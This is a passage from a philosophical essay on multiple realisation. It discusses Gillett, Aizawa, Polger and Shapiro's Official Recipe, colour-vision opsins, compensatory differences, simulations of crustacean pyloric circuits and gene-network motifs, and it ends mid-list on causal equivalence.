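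Gillett disagreed in 2003. The atoms in steel have different properties and relations from the atoms in aluminium, and each set gives its corkscrew the power to remove corks, so Gillett counted two sets of realisers. But Gillett did not count every difference in composition as a different realisation. Aizawa recounts the example of two aluminium corkscrews, one of which has a yellow tinge from a trace element that does not bond with the aluminium or change its structure. The same arrangement of aluminium atoms makes both corkscrews rigid, so there is only one realisation.

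Both philosophers test for relevance, but Gillett asks whether each realiser helps to give the whole its power, while Shapiro asks whether the *difference* between the realisers matters. The two metals may pass even Shapiro's test, since a metallurgist would explain the rigidity of steel and of aluminium differently. They fail if we start from the rigidity of the whole corkscrew, as a flat theorist would, because both corkscrews are rigid. Gillett therefore complained that Shapiro had assumed the flat view without defending it.

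Polger and Shapiro, whom Aizawa quotes, think Gillett's standard implies that tiny differences in potassium atoms could make psychology autonomous from neuroscience, which they say would be odd. Aizawa replies that multiple realisation is relative to levels, so a difference between atoms would show nothing about neurons. Similarly, the steel and aluminium corkscrews could be two realisations at the level of atoms and one at the level of levers and screws. Aizawa adds that multiple realisation, like sexual reproduction, could be very common without being trivial. That seems right, but it means accepting that many cases of multiple realisation will have no bearing on whether psychology is autonomous.

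### The Official Recipe

Polger and Shapiro start from that question about psychology. Putnam used multiple realisation against the identity theory, so they think that a difference between realisers should count only if it is at least an apparent obstacle to identifying mental kinds with brain kinds. Their "Official Recipe" has four conditions, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. One model or system of classification, S₁, puts As and Bs in the same kind.
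2. Another, S₂, puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead S₂ to separate As from Bs are among those that lead S₁ to group them together.
4. The difference that S₂ marks between As and Bs is distinct from the variation within the kind that S₁ recognises.

The classifications are supposed to come from actual sciences, such as psychology for S₁ and neuroscience for S₂, so that nobody can create a case of multiple realisation by inventing a category to fit.

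To illustrate the third and fourth conditions, Godman's review *The Multiple Realization Book*, which shares its title with the book, recommends the example of watches. A mechanical watch gets its energy from winding and controls its movement with an escapement, while a quartz watch uses a battery and an oscillating crystal. Some classifications group both as watches, and others separate them by their source of energy and means of control. Those features also enable each watch to tell the time, so the third condition holds, whereas it would fail for two watches that differed only in colour.

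A watch that runs fast and one that runs slow fail the fourth condition, because watches of any one kind vary in this way. Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths also fail it. Handle length is relevant to pulling corks, but a small difference in length is only a difference between individual corkscrews. An hourglass and a watch fail at the first step, since an hourglass is not "watch-like" enough, according to the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization*.

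Aizawa asked in the comments on Polger and Shapiro's blog post whether their conditions were meant to be necessary or sufficient. They answered that meeting the conditions is both necessary and sufficient for being evidence of multiple realisation, as they currently understand it, though they might add further conditions. This matters because they use the conditions mostly to reject cases, and failing a condition rules out a case only if the condition is necessary.

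Networks A and B meet the conditions. S₁ can classify networks by their outputs, and S₂ can classify them, as Bland did, by the function that each unit computes. Those functions also make each network compute exclusive-or. The fourth condition holds because A and B never differ in their outputs.

The result is less clear if we compare network A with a copy whose OR unit has weights and a threshold ten times as large. Bland's classification puts the two OR units in the same kind, so the networks count as one realisation. An engineer who sorts units by the size of their weights would put them in different kinds, and the networks might then count as two. Mark Couch has raised a similar problem for the sciences, where researchers in the same field do not always agree on how to classify things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro responded that scientific classifications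 are evidence of real distinctions, and that any evidence can mislead. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they let scientists decide by fiat, but it does not help much when two classifications are both correct and serve different purposes, as the two ways of sorting units do.

The recipe does not depend on the flat view. Polger and Shapiro say that their approach makes no assumption about which account of realisation is right. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* combines it with a version of Gillett's account, in which the realisers include both the properties and the organisation of the components. It concludes that cases meeting all four conditions are fairly easy to find in biology, so people who accept the recipe can still disagree about how often it is satisfied.

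### Camera eyes and compound eyes

A human eye works like a camera, with a single lens that focuses light onto a single retina. A fly's compound eye, as described in National Geographic's *Inside the Eye*, divides the light among thousands of units, each with its own lens and light-sensitive cells. The recipe applies to the two as follows:

1. A classification of organs by what they do puts both in the same kind, because both are organs of sight.
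2. A classification by structure separates them. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, for example, divides the complex eyes of living animals into chambered eyes, which include camera eyes, and compound eyes.
3. The arrangement of lenses and light-sensitive cells is what separates them in the second classification, and it is also part of what enables each to see.
4. Human eyes vary in how well they focus, and fly eyes presumably vary too, but no amount of such variation would turn one design into the other.

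Godman reports that Polger and Shapiro accept this as a genuine case of multiple realisation in their 2016 book, but they seem to have said the opposite four years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro (2012), in *Identity, variability, and multiple realization in the special sciences*, rejected the claim that camera and compound eyes "with different photoreceptive chemicals in their retinal cones" are a case of multiple realisation. Such eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but they are most sensitive to different wavelengths of light, so under a finer description they do different things in different ways. Neither description shows them performing the same function in different ways.

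One possible explanation is that the recipe changed. In 2012 the fourth condition required the difference between realisers to be "greater than" the individual differences within the kind, but in 2016 it had to be "distinct from" them. The new wording is better because a watch that loses an hour a day differs greatly from an accurate one, but only in the way watches often differ. However, Polger and Shapiro describe the differences between the two versions as small, and according to the encyclopedia, the 2012 rejection relied on the third condition, which stayed much the same.

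It seems more likely that the two verdicts concern different comparisons. Compound eyes do not have retinal cones like ours, and an argument about sensitivity to wavelengths concerns the chemicals in an eye rather than the arrangement of its lenses. Two eyes with the same design but different pigments could well fail the third condition, even though a camera eye and a compound eye pass it. If so, Polger and Shapiro did not change their minds about compound eyes, and the encyclopedia's summary treats two examples as one.

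Accepting the 2016 verdict requires some leniency about what counts as the same function. Couch argued in 2004 that even octopus and primate eyes, both camera-type, do not strictly share a function. They have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. If these differences rule out a shared function, human and fly eyes surely do not share one either. Polger and Shapiro must therefore allow members of one kind to perform differently. Godman criticises them for being stricter elsewhere, when they treat unequal performance as a reason to deny that two groups of animals have the same visual capacity. Godman points out that psychologists study kinds such as working memory even though individuals vary in how well they perform.

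### Two forms of a pigment

The dispute over human colour vision is also mainly about how much variation one kind can contain. Aizawa and Gillett think that normal colour vision is multiply realised within our species, by slightly different pigments in different people's eyes.

Human colour vision depends on comparing signals from three types of cone cell, called red, green and blue. The pigment molecules in each cone include an opsin, a protein that determines which wavelengths the pigment absorbs best. Opsins are chains of amino acids, and at position 180 of the red opsin, roughly 56 per cent of people have serine and 44 per cent have alanine. Aizawa and Gillett quote measurements that Merbs and Nathans published in 1992, in which the serine form absorbed most strongly at 556.7 nanometres and the alanine form at 552.4, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.1. The peaks differ by only 4.3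 nanometres, which is less than 1 per cent.

Vision scientists commonly screen people with the Ishihara test, a set of plates covered in coloured dots. People with normal colour vision easily see a numeral on each plate, while people with a colour deficiency fail to see one or more of the numerals. People with either form of the red pigment can pass the test.

The Rayleigh test is more sensitive than the Ishihara test. A person looks at a field with one half lit at 589 nanometres, and adjusts a mixture of light at 545 and 670 nanometres in the other half until the two halves match. People who have passed the Ishihara test still choose different mixtures. The lens and other parts of the eye in front of the cones cause some of this variation by filtering the light. In 1994, He and Shevell had people make a second match, with light at 620 nanometres in place of 670, and traced some of the variation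 to the cone pigments themselves.

Aizawa and Gillett conclude that people with different pigments share the property of normal colour vision. This property has different realisers in different people, because the opsins' absorption properties help to realise it and differ between the two forms. They point out that vision scientists have kept normal colour vision as a single category. The green pigment also has two forms at position 180, so researchers could have split the category into four, or into dozens by including rarer variants.

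Polger and Shapiro reply that the case fails their fourth condition, because the differences among the opsins are not distinct from the individual differences among people with normal colour vision. On their view, the serine and alanine forms are like corkscrew handles of slightly different lengths. Strappini and colleagues, who otherwise sympathise with Aizawa and Gillett, set a stricter standard in 2020, under which even slight differences in colour perception between the two groups would rule out multiple realisation.

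Aizawa answers that a property can stay the same while individuals who have it vary. Researchers here use "normal colour vision" to mean only the ability to make certain discriminations, and people whose Rayleigh matches differ can still have that ability. This seems a good answer to Strappini and colleagues. It is less effective against Polger and Shapiro, who can agree that all these people have normal colour vision and still say that the pigments explain only how individuals differ within that kind.

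Aizawa also objects that, to fit the case into their recipe, Polger and Shapiro need a classification of *people* by the wavelengths to which they are most sensitive, whereas vision scientists classify opsins this way. The objection has some force, since on the dimensioned view the realisers are properties of the opsins. But He and Shevell suggested that their double test might be useful for sorting people with normal vision into subtypes, so vision scientists have at least considered such a classification.

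A reviewer of Aizawa's paper suggested that normal colour vision is a set of similar properties, one for each exact pattern of discrimination, rather than a single property. Aizawa replies with the example of a different protein, transducin. When a pigment molecule absorbs light, its opsin becomes active and binds to a transducin molecule. The transducin then activates an enzyme, and further steps change the cone's signal. The wavelength affects whether the pigment absorbs the light, but transducin acts only after absorption. Two people could therefore have transducins with different binding properties and still make exactly the same colour matches. So even if we replaced normal colour vision with many finely defined abilities, each could be multiply realised.

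Aizawa and Gillett call the opsins "parallel" realisers because differences among them produce corresponding differences in colour discrimination, and they call proteins such as transducin "orthogonal" realisers because differences among them do not. The distinction is useful, but the transducin example has weaker support. Researchers have measured the absorption peaks of the opsins, whereas Aizawa infers from known mutations that people's transducins probably differ in the relevant properties. Some differences in transducin would also affect vision, since a form that could not bind at all would stop the cone from responding to light.

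Polger and Shapiro might also dismiss the harmless differences as mere variation. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, they say that the wings of two crows are not different realisations of a wing just because they have different numbers of feathers. A difference in transducin that leaves every colour match unchanged may be no more relevant than an extra feather. The opsins clearly differ in a relevant way, but their differences also change what people can do. A more convincing example would need realisers that differ in relevant ways while the ability stays exactly the same.

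### The grain objection

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that many supposed cases of multiple realisation depend on describing minds more coarsely than brains. We say that a human and an octopus are both hungry based on loose similarities in what affects them and how they behave, but we say that their brains are in different states based on anatomical details. We could find multiple realisation almost anywhere by that method. Bechtel and Mundale held that if we describe minds and brains at the same level of detail, a single mental kind will correspond to a single brain kind.

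Colour vision shows how this could happen. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the red pigment alone determines a person's Rayleigh match:

| | Pigment described coarsely, as "red pigment" | Pigment described finely, as the serine or alanine form |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision described coarsely, as passing the Ishihara test** | one ability, one realiser | one ability, two realisers |
| **Vision described finely, by Rayleigh match** | two abilities, one realiser | two abilities, two realisers |

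Only the upper right cell, which combines a coarse description of vision with a fine description of the pigment, looks like multiple realisation.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of examples such as octopus hunger, but it does not follow that matching the grain will always remove multiple realisation. Networks A and B give the same output for every input, so no finer description of their outputs will separate them. A coarser description that fits the components of both, such as "three threshold units connected in this way", also fits many networks that do not compute exclusive-or. Describing A and B as "units arranged to compute exclusive-or" only repeats the property that the components were supposed to realise.

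It is also hard to say when a description of a mind and a description of a brain have the same grain. Anatomists can measure brain regions in millimetres, but hunger has no similar scale. Researchers would have to see whether an independently useful brain category corresponds to an independently useful psychological one, and the answer could differ from case to case. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, argues that in early vision they often do not correspond. Comparisons between species show different physical mechanisms producing common functional properties at several levels, and Weiskopf thinks recognising these properties does not require ad hoc coarse categories.

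### Compensatory differences

Aizawa's most direct reply to worries about grain uses what he calls compensatory differences. When two properties together realise a third, a change in one can offset a change in the other, so that the third stays exactly the same however finely we measure it.

The electrical resistance of a wire is a simple example. As a textbook from Michigan State University explains, a uniform wire's resistance is proportional to its length L and inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area A. If ρ stands for the resistivity of the material, then

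R = ρ × L × (1/A)

Take a metal for which ρ is 0.02 when we measure length in metres, area in square millimetres and resistance in ohms:

| Wire | L | 1/A | L × (1/A) | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 ohms |
| Second | 20 | 1/2 | 10 | 0.2 ohms |
| Third | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.4 ohms |

The third wire is twice as long as the first and has twice the resistance, so the difference in the realiser produces a difference in the realised property, as with the opsins. The second wire is also twice as long as the first, but it has twice the cross-sectional area, so its resistance is the same. Length and cross-sectional area are both relevant to resistance, whereas the colour of a corkscrew is irrelevant to removing corks.

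Differences between people's cones could similarly cancel out. Aizawa and Gillett list the length of a cone's light-catching segment and the concentration of pigment in it among the factors that determine the cone's sensitivity. For a given pigment, the share of light that the segment absorbs depends on the product of length and concentration. If one person's segments are a fifth shorter than another's but have a pigment concentration a quarter higher, the product is the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Other things being equal, the two people's cones would absorb the same share of light at every wavelength, so even a Rayleigh test could not tell them apart.

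A suspicion behind both the grain objection and the dispute about opsins is that different realisers only ever share something unspecific. Two molecules may both be polar, for instance, but to different degrees. Philosophers call an unspecific property, such as having some resistance or other, a *determinable*, and an exact one, such as having a resistance of 0.2 ohms, a *determinate*. The first two wires share the determinate property. Compensatory differences therefore show that different realisers can share a determinate property, which is also relevant to Shapiro's argument that such realisers will fall under few common laws.

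Polger and Shapiro nevertheless deny that this is multiple realisation. In the comments on their post about evidence, they say that multiple realisation is supposed to block reduction, and they doubt that anyone has thought that compensatory adjustments do so. Their denial is a little surprising, because the first two wires seem to satisfy the recipe. An engineer might classify them together by resistance, while a catalogue that sorts wires by thickness would separate them. Thickness also helps determine each wire's resistance, and the two wires have the same resistance. Polger and Shapiro could reply that a difference in thickness is not a difference in kind, but they would then need to explain why the catalogue uses the wrong sort of classification.

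Their point about reduction is stronger. The formula that guarantees the two wires the same resistance also gives a single physical condition that both meet, namely that ρ × L × (1/A) equals 0.2. Fodor's ways of paying for something, by contrast, form a "wildly disjunctive" list. The OR unit in network A still meets a single condition after an engineer multiplies its weights and threshold by ten, because the ratio of each weight to the threshold is still 1. Networks A and B have no such simple quantity in common. So compensation can keep the realised property exactly the same, but compensation gives the opponent of reduction little help where a formula connects the realisers.

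Aizawa responded to Polger and Shapiro with the example of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which moves the eyes to keep an image steady on the retina when the head turns. People's heads grow between infancy and adulthood, so the reflex apparently has to adapt to keep working properly. Aizawa argues that natural selection should favour mechanisms that keep a function more or less constant in this way. Polger and Shapiro answer that evolution produces all sorts of things, sometimes including convergence that meets their criteria, but that they would not generally expect it to. A reflex that stays only "more or less" constant might also still change slightly. To show that a function stays exactly the same in a living system, researchers would need to measure both the compensating factors and the result, as they can in some neural circuits.

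## Evidence from neural circuits and gene networks

The best-studied of these circuits controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles involved in digestion and continues throughout the animal's life. The circuit has about a dozen neurons, and researchers can identify the same cells in every animal. The cells fire in bursts, in three phases:

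1. the anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, which share electrical connections and together act as a pacemaker
2. the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron
3. the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons

One cycle takes about a second and a half in lobsters. The pacemaker can oscillate without the other cells, but the three-phase rhythm is a property of the whole circuit.

All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory, so the order of firing depends on how quickly cells recover. The pacemaker silences the LP and PY neurons, and each fires a rebound burst once the inhibition wears off. The LP neuron is inhibited mostly by the AB neuron, whose effect fades quickly, while the PY neurons are inhibited mostly by the PD neurons, whose effect fades slowly. This difference helps the LP neuron recover first.

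### Twenty million simulated circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set the properties of its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with one cell for the pacemaker, one for the LP neuron and one for all the PY neurons. Each cell had up to eight types of membrane conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a given type of ion channel. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, all of which behaved in isolation like real cells.

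Seven synapses connected the cells. Their strengths ranged from 0, which amounts to no synapse, to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage while the signal lasts. The three synapses onto the PY neuron had six possible strengths, and the other four had five. The number of possible circuits was therefore

5 × 5 × 6 × 6³ × 5⁴ = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them and applied increasingly strict criteria to the results:

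| Group | Criterion | Circuits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyloric-like | the pacemaker stops before LP starts, and LP starts and stops before PY does | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle period and burst length, all fall within the range for 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Near-copies of one medium-speed pyloric circuit | all 15 features differ from that circuit's by less than 10% | 633 | 0.003% |

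The range for each feature was the lobsters' average plus or minus two standard deviations, so a cycle could last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds.

Most of the circuits failed to produce a good pyloric rhythm. In some, a cell stayed silent or fired continuously. In others, the bursts were irregular or the PY neuron fired before the LP neuron. Circuits with identical synapses could fail in any of these ways or produce a good rhythm, depending on which cells they contained. The pattern and strengths of the connections are therefore not sufficient to produce the pyloric rhythm.

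The circuits that worked still varied widely. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a pyloric rhythm. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, and it exceeded 3 nanosiemens in just 0.1 per cent of the pyloric circuits. Prinz and colleagues showed two circuits whose rhythms look almost the same, although every conductance they displayed differs at least threefold between the two. Most synapses covered the full range even among the near-copies. The choice of pacemaker mattered more there, because it largely determined the speed of the rhythm.

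Biologists call this degeneracy. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, defines it as different processes or structures leading to the same result. His classic example is the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences of DNA can specify the same amino acid. Bernard warns that degeneracy can make averages misleading. If an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4 sometimes gives about 2 and sometimes about −2, its average answer is close to 0, which is not a square root of 4. Similarly, a drug that blocks one type of channel may disrupt the rhythm in some animals and do nothing in others, and the average effect may describe none of them well.

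The biologists' definition doesn't specify how different the structures have to be, and philosophers disagree about this. The simulations also show only that the pyloric rhythm is multiply *realisable*, not that real animals produce it in relevantly different ways.

### Differences between animals

In an abstract for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting, Marder (2018) reports that many of the parameters that matter to circuits in this ganglion vary two- to sixfold. Some of this could be measurement error, but there is good reason to think much of it is real. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reports that the two PD neurons within one animal are more alike than PD neurons from different animals, both in their conductances and in their levels of the RNA from which cells make ion channels, a pattern that random error would not produce.

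A sixfold range is still much narrower than the one in the simulations, where a synapse could be absent or very strong. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether animals build their circuits from such varied parameters. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a model can show which combinations would work without showing which ones animals use.

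*Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* describes a model of the leech's heartbeat circuit in which a single set of motor neuron conductances reproduced the slightly different timing in each of six leeches, as long as the synapses had close to the strengths measured in each animal. The neurons' own conductances therefore did not need to differ between animals. But other sets of conductances also worked, so they may have differed anyway.

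Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, looked for conductance differences that offset one another, which could help explain how a rhythm stays much the same when conductances vary. They studied the crab's LP neuron, which starts its burst at about the same point in the cycle whether the rhythm is fast or slow. They found no linear correlation between the neuron's synaptic currents and the currents through its own voltage-gated channels, so a simple trade-off between the two does not seem to explain the steady timing. Several properties of the synaptic input did correlate with the cycle period and with the point at which the burst began, so the synapses may help to keep the timing steady.

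### Heating the circuit

Disturbing a healthy rhythm may reveal differences that were not visible before. Temperature is a convenient disturbance because crabs are cold-blooded, and *Cancer borealis* lives in water that can vary between 8 and 24°C in a day. Warming speeds up some processes in a neuron more than others, so it could easily upset their balance.

Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, studied why temperature changes usually do not disrupt the pyloric rhythm in crabs. According to the review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, the rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises, but each cell keeps its place in the cycle, both in living crabs and in dissected ganglia. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that the rhythm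 stays normal from about 7 to 27°C.

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used drugs to isolate the pacemaker from the rest of the circuit and heated it from 7 to 31°C. At moderate temperatures, it sped up just as the intact circuit does and still spent the same fraction of each cycle firing. Above 23°C, some crabs' pacemakers sped up, others slowed down, and many stopped, apparently in two qualitatively different ways. Marder interprets such "crashes" as revealing differences in the underlying parameters that are not visible in the normal rhythm.

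Researchers cannot easily measure every conductance in a crab's circuit before heating it, so Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, tested the idea on models. They built 7,690 circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and fire alternately, almost exactly half a cycle apart. They then weakened or strengthened one type of channel at a time, in fifteen steps each way, and measured how much the timing shifted. Circuits that had behaved alike often responded very differently. Particular combinations of conductances predicted a circuit's response, even without information about the other conductances. This supports Marder's interpretation, although the models had two neurons rather than a dozen and the disturbance was not heat.

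### Whether the working circuits form one region

Each circuit in these models corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each conductance. The points for circuits that produce a pyloric rhythm might form a single connected region, so that one working circuit could change gradually into another without losing the rhythm, or they might form separate regions.

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, using a version of the 2004 model. They varied all 31 parameters (eight conductances in each of three cells and the strengths of seven synapses). Testing every combination of five values per parameter would have taken 5³¹ simulations, or more than 10²¹, so they instead ran 18.5 million with randomly chosen values. All three cells produced bursts in about 174,000 of these.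 They used this subset to train an artificial neural network to estimate which parameter values were likely to have produced a given rhythm, then gave the network 18 features of a rhythm recorded from a crab.

Gonçalves and colleagues chose two very different sets of parameters that both reproduced the recording, and found a path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. But a step in the wrong direction destroyed the rhythm, even though it was only a twenty-seventh as long as the path. So the circuit tolerates large changes in its parameters only if they change together in the right way.

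The same study helps to explain how parameters compensate for one another. Most pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated across all the working circuits, yet circuits rarely worked when the researchers drew each parameter separately from its range of plausible values. When they fixed 29 parameters at values from one working circuit and varied the other two, only a narrow set of values worked, and the two parameters were often strongly correlated. For example, a cell with more of the potassium conductance A needed more of the conductance H. Earlier experiments on PD and LP neurons had shown that forcing a cell to make more of the A channel increases the H current.

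If many other parameters also differ between crabs, two currents could compensate for each other within every crab and still show no correlation across the group. The lack of correlation in Anwar and colleagues' result is therefore only weak evidence against compensation.

Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out other solutions in isolated regions of parameter space. Finding one path between working circuits also does not show that every working circuit connects to every other.

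### Changing the synapses and changing the cells

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, asked which parameters matter most. They generated 100 models of the circuit, each with 27 conductances in its cells and 7 in its synapses. The conductances differed widely between models, but the rhythms were similar. They then changed either all the cell conductances or all the synaptic ones by random amounts, raising the maximum change in steps to 100 per cent. At each step they made 1,000 altered versions of every model. They trained a classifier to identify which versions still had a pyloric rhythm.

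All 100 models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their cells. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the cell changes altered 27 parameters and the synapse changes only 7. Fournier and colleagues also varied just two conductances at a time in two of the models and mapped the results. The rhythm survived in 62 to 94 per cent of the mapped area for pairs of synapses, but in only 49 to 61 per cent for pairs of cell conductances. This suggests that the difference is not simply due to the number of changes, although the cell conductances they mapped were the two largest.

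The result may also depend on the type of circuit. All the synapses here are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect as the receiving cell approaches its minimum voltage. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that synapses might matter more in circuits dominated by excitation. The result is consistent with the leech model, in which synapses largely determined the timing, because whether a rhythm survives is a separate question from exactly when each cell fires.

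### Do the animals have different realisers?

On the dimensioned view, the realisers of the pyloric rhythm are the conductances of the cells and synapses and the connections between the cells. If two crabs differ threefold in a conductance that helps to produce the rhythm, they have different sets of realisers at the same level, so the rhythm is multiply realised. By this standard, probably every crab has its own realisation. Aizawa and Gillett can accept this, but Polger and Shapiro object to this kind of abundance.

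The answer is less certain under the Official Recipe. Physiologists classify all these rhythms as pyloric, and the conductances help to produce them, so the first and third conditions seem to hold. The second is doubtful, because it requires the realisers to belong to different *kinds* in some science. Physiologists call a cell an LP neuron whether it has a lot of a certain channel or only a little, so they treat the variation much as Polger and Shapiro treat corkscrew handles of different lengths. The fourth condition is also doubtful for some of the differences. Changing the pacemaker changes the speed of the rhythm, but pyloric rhythms of the same kind differ in speed anyway.

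Some of the simulated circuits are better candidates for multiple realisation. In the 2004 study, three of the five model LP neurons had a calcium-dependent potassium conductance and two had none. Two of the six model PY neurons lacked the slow calcium conductance and had three or four times as much of the fast one as the others. Every combination of cells could produce a pyloric rhythm, so some working circuits used a type of channel that others lacked, and some lacked a synapse that others had. Classifying the circuits by channel type or by wiring would therefore put them in different kinds. But the measured differences between animals are mostly differences of degree, since a conductance that varies sixfold is still present in every animal measured, so the clearest differences in kind are in the models.

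The two types of crash are good evidence that the pacemakers of real crabs differ in ways that matter, but not that they work on different principles. A difference of degree can lead to qualitatively different failures. Under a heavy enough load, for example, a short steel column is crushed while a long thin one buckles, although the two differ only in their proportions.

Gonçalves and colleagues' two circuits may be of different kinds even though one can change gradually into the other. Red changes gradually into yellow, and they are different colours. But because the rhythm doesn't break along the path between the circuits, any boundary between kinds would, at least in this case, have to come from something else.

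The same ganglion contains a clearer contrast. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* compares the pyloric rhythm with the gastric mill rhythm, which works over a similar range of temperatures. The pyloric rhythm depends on a pacemaker, whose conductances must stay in balance as the temperature changes. The gastric mill rhythm has no such pacemaker and arises from the way its neurons inhibit one another, so it mainly needs the neurons to keep firing and the synapses to stay strong enough. Physiologists already distinguish these two kinds of oscillator, and the distinction explains how each tolerates heat. This probably satisfies the recipe, but the two rhythms are quite different, and the property they share, staying rhythmic as the temperature changes, is rather unspecific.

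### Two ways to speed up a gene

Gene networks provide examples in which the wiring itself differs. Cells make proteins from genes, and some of these proteins, called transcription factors, switch other genes on or off. Certain patterns of regulation, called network motifs, occur far more often in real cells than in randomly connected networks. Fang argues in *Multiple Realization in Systems Biology* that two of these motifs realise the same function in different ways.

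The function is a short response time. When a cell needs a protein, the response time is how long the protein takes to get halfway from its starting level to its final level. Suppose that a gene makes protein at a constant rate β, and that the cell loses a fraction α of the protein per unit of time. Starting from nothing, the amount of protein after time t is

z(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

The level approaches β/α and reaches half that value after (ln 2)/α. Producing the protein faster raises the final level but does not change the response time. A cell can respond faster by starting with a high rate of production and reducing it later, and the two motifs reduce it in different ways. In the table below, A is the protein that switches on the gene for Z, an arrow means "activates" and ⊣ means "represses". The numbers are for an idealised case in which α is 1 per hour, the cell needs 100 units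 of Z, and repression acts like a perfectly sharp switch.

| Circuit | Wiring | Initial production per hour | Time to reach 50 units | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regulation, slow production | A → Z | 100 | 42 minutes | 100 |
| Simple regulation, fast production | A → Z | 500 | 6 minutes | 500 |
| Negative autoregulation | A → Z, Z ⊣ Z | 500 | 6 minutes | 100 |
| Incoherent feed-forward loop | A → Z, A → Y, Y ⊣ Z | 500 | 6 minutes | 100 |

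In negative autoregulation, Z represses its own gene once it reaches 100 units. In the feed-forward loop, A also switches on a second gene, which makes Y. When enough Y has built up, it cuts the production of Z to 100 units an hour, which is enough to replace what the cell loses. If this happens after about 13 minutes, when Z first reaches 100, the level of Z follows the same curve in both circuits. If it happens later, Z rises above 100 and then falls back.

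In the idealised case, therefore, the realisers differ in a relevant way and still produce exactly the same result, which was not true of the opsins in colour vision. Real circuits are unlikely to match exactly. Fang gives evidence that both motifs respond faster than simple regulation does, but not that they are equally fast.

Fang checks the motifs against the four conditions of the Official Recipe. Systems biologists classify the motifs as different kinds because their causal structures differ. They also group the motifs by function, as when the biologist Uri Alon writes of "three different ways to speed the response time". (The third is simple regulation, for example with faster breakdown of the protein, which makes α larger.) The differences in wiring between the motifs help to explain why each is fast. These differences are also distinct from ordinary variation in how well a circuit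 performs.

The first condition is perhaps the least secure. Fang concedes that systems biology has no explicit classification by function, and infers one from how biologists describe their results. The inference seems reasonable, because several research groups attribute the same functions to different motifs.

Polger and Shapiro could also object that the two motifs work in the same way, because each starts with rapid production and then represses it. This description is correct and explains a good deal, but it leaves out how each circuit applies the repression, which matters if something goes wrong. If someone injected extra Z into the cell, negative autoregulation would switch the gene off until the excess had gone, while the feed-forward loop would continue to make Z. If the gene for Y failed, the feed-forward loop would produce far too much Z, but negative autoregulation would be unaffected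 because it doesn't use Y. Waiter's and winged corkscrews also share a general description, and Polger and Shapiro still count them as different realisations.

The same conclusion follows more directly on the dimensioned view. The realisers are the rates at which the genes make protein, the thresholds for repression and the relations among the genes. Both the properties and the relations differ between the motifs, and the genes and proteins are at the same level. Unlike the crabs' circuits, the two motifs also differ in topology, so a defender of topological realisation would have to say that two topologies can realise one function.

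Fang's second pair of motifs comes from the development of embryos. Cells in an embryo detect their position from the concentration of signalling proteins called morphogens, and the resulting pattern is surprisingly insensitive to changes in how much morphogen the embryo makes. One reason is that some morphogens speed up their own breakdown, as Hedgehog and Wingless do in fruit flies. Hedgehog increases the production of its receptor, which increases the breakdown of Hedgehog. Wingless has a receptor that slows its breakdown, and it reduces the production of that receptor. Hedgehog's route has two positive steps and Wingless's has two negative ones, so the overall effect on breakdown is positive in both.

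This seems to be another, slightly weaker case of multiple realisation. The simple rule that two negatives make a positive describes both routes, and Fang says less about whether the resulting patterns are equally stable.

Polger and Shapiro argued that multiple realisation is common in artefacts but relatively rare in nature. Fang replies that these motifs occur in many species, from bacteria and yeast to humans, so multiple realisation is not an exception. The examples show that it occurs in nature without a designer. They are weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because finding the same two motifs in a hundred species does not identify another function that is multiply realised. To show that multiple realisation is common, someone would need to take a representative sample of biological functions and count how many have more than one kind of realiser.

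## Must realisers be causally equivalent for their shared property to explain anything?

Two gene motifs, or the pacemakers of two crabs, can do the same thing in normal conditions and still fail in different ways. This raises the question of how a property shared by such different systems could explain anything they do. Some philosophers think it can only if its realisers are causally equivalent, and others think it can even if they aren't. They disagree partly because "causally equivalent" has several meanings.

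### Four senses of causal equivalence

Two realisers may be equivalent in:

- *all their powers*: whatever one enables its bearer to do or undergo, in any circumstances, the other does too
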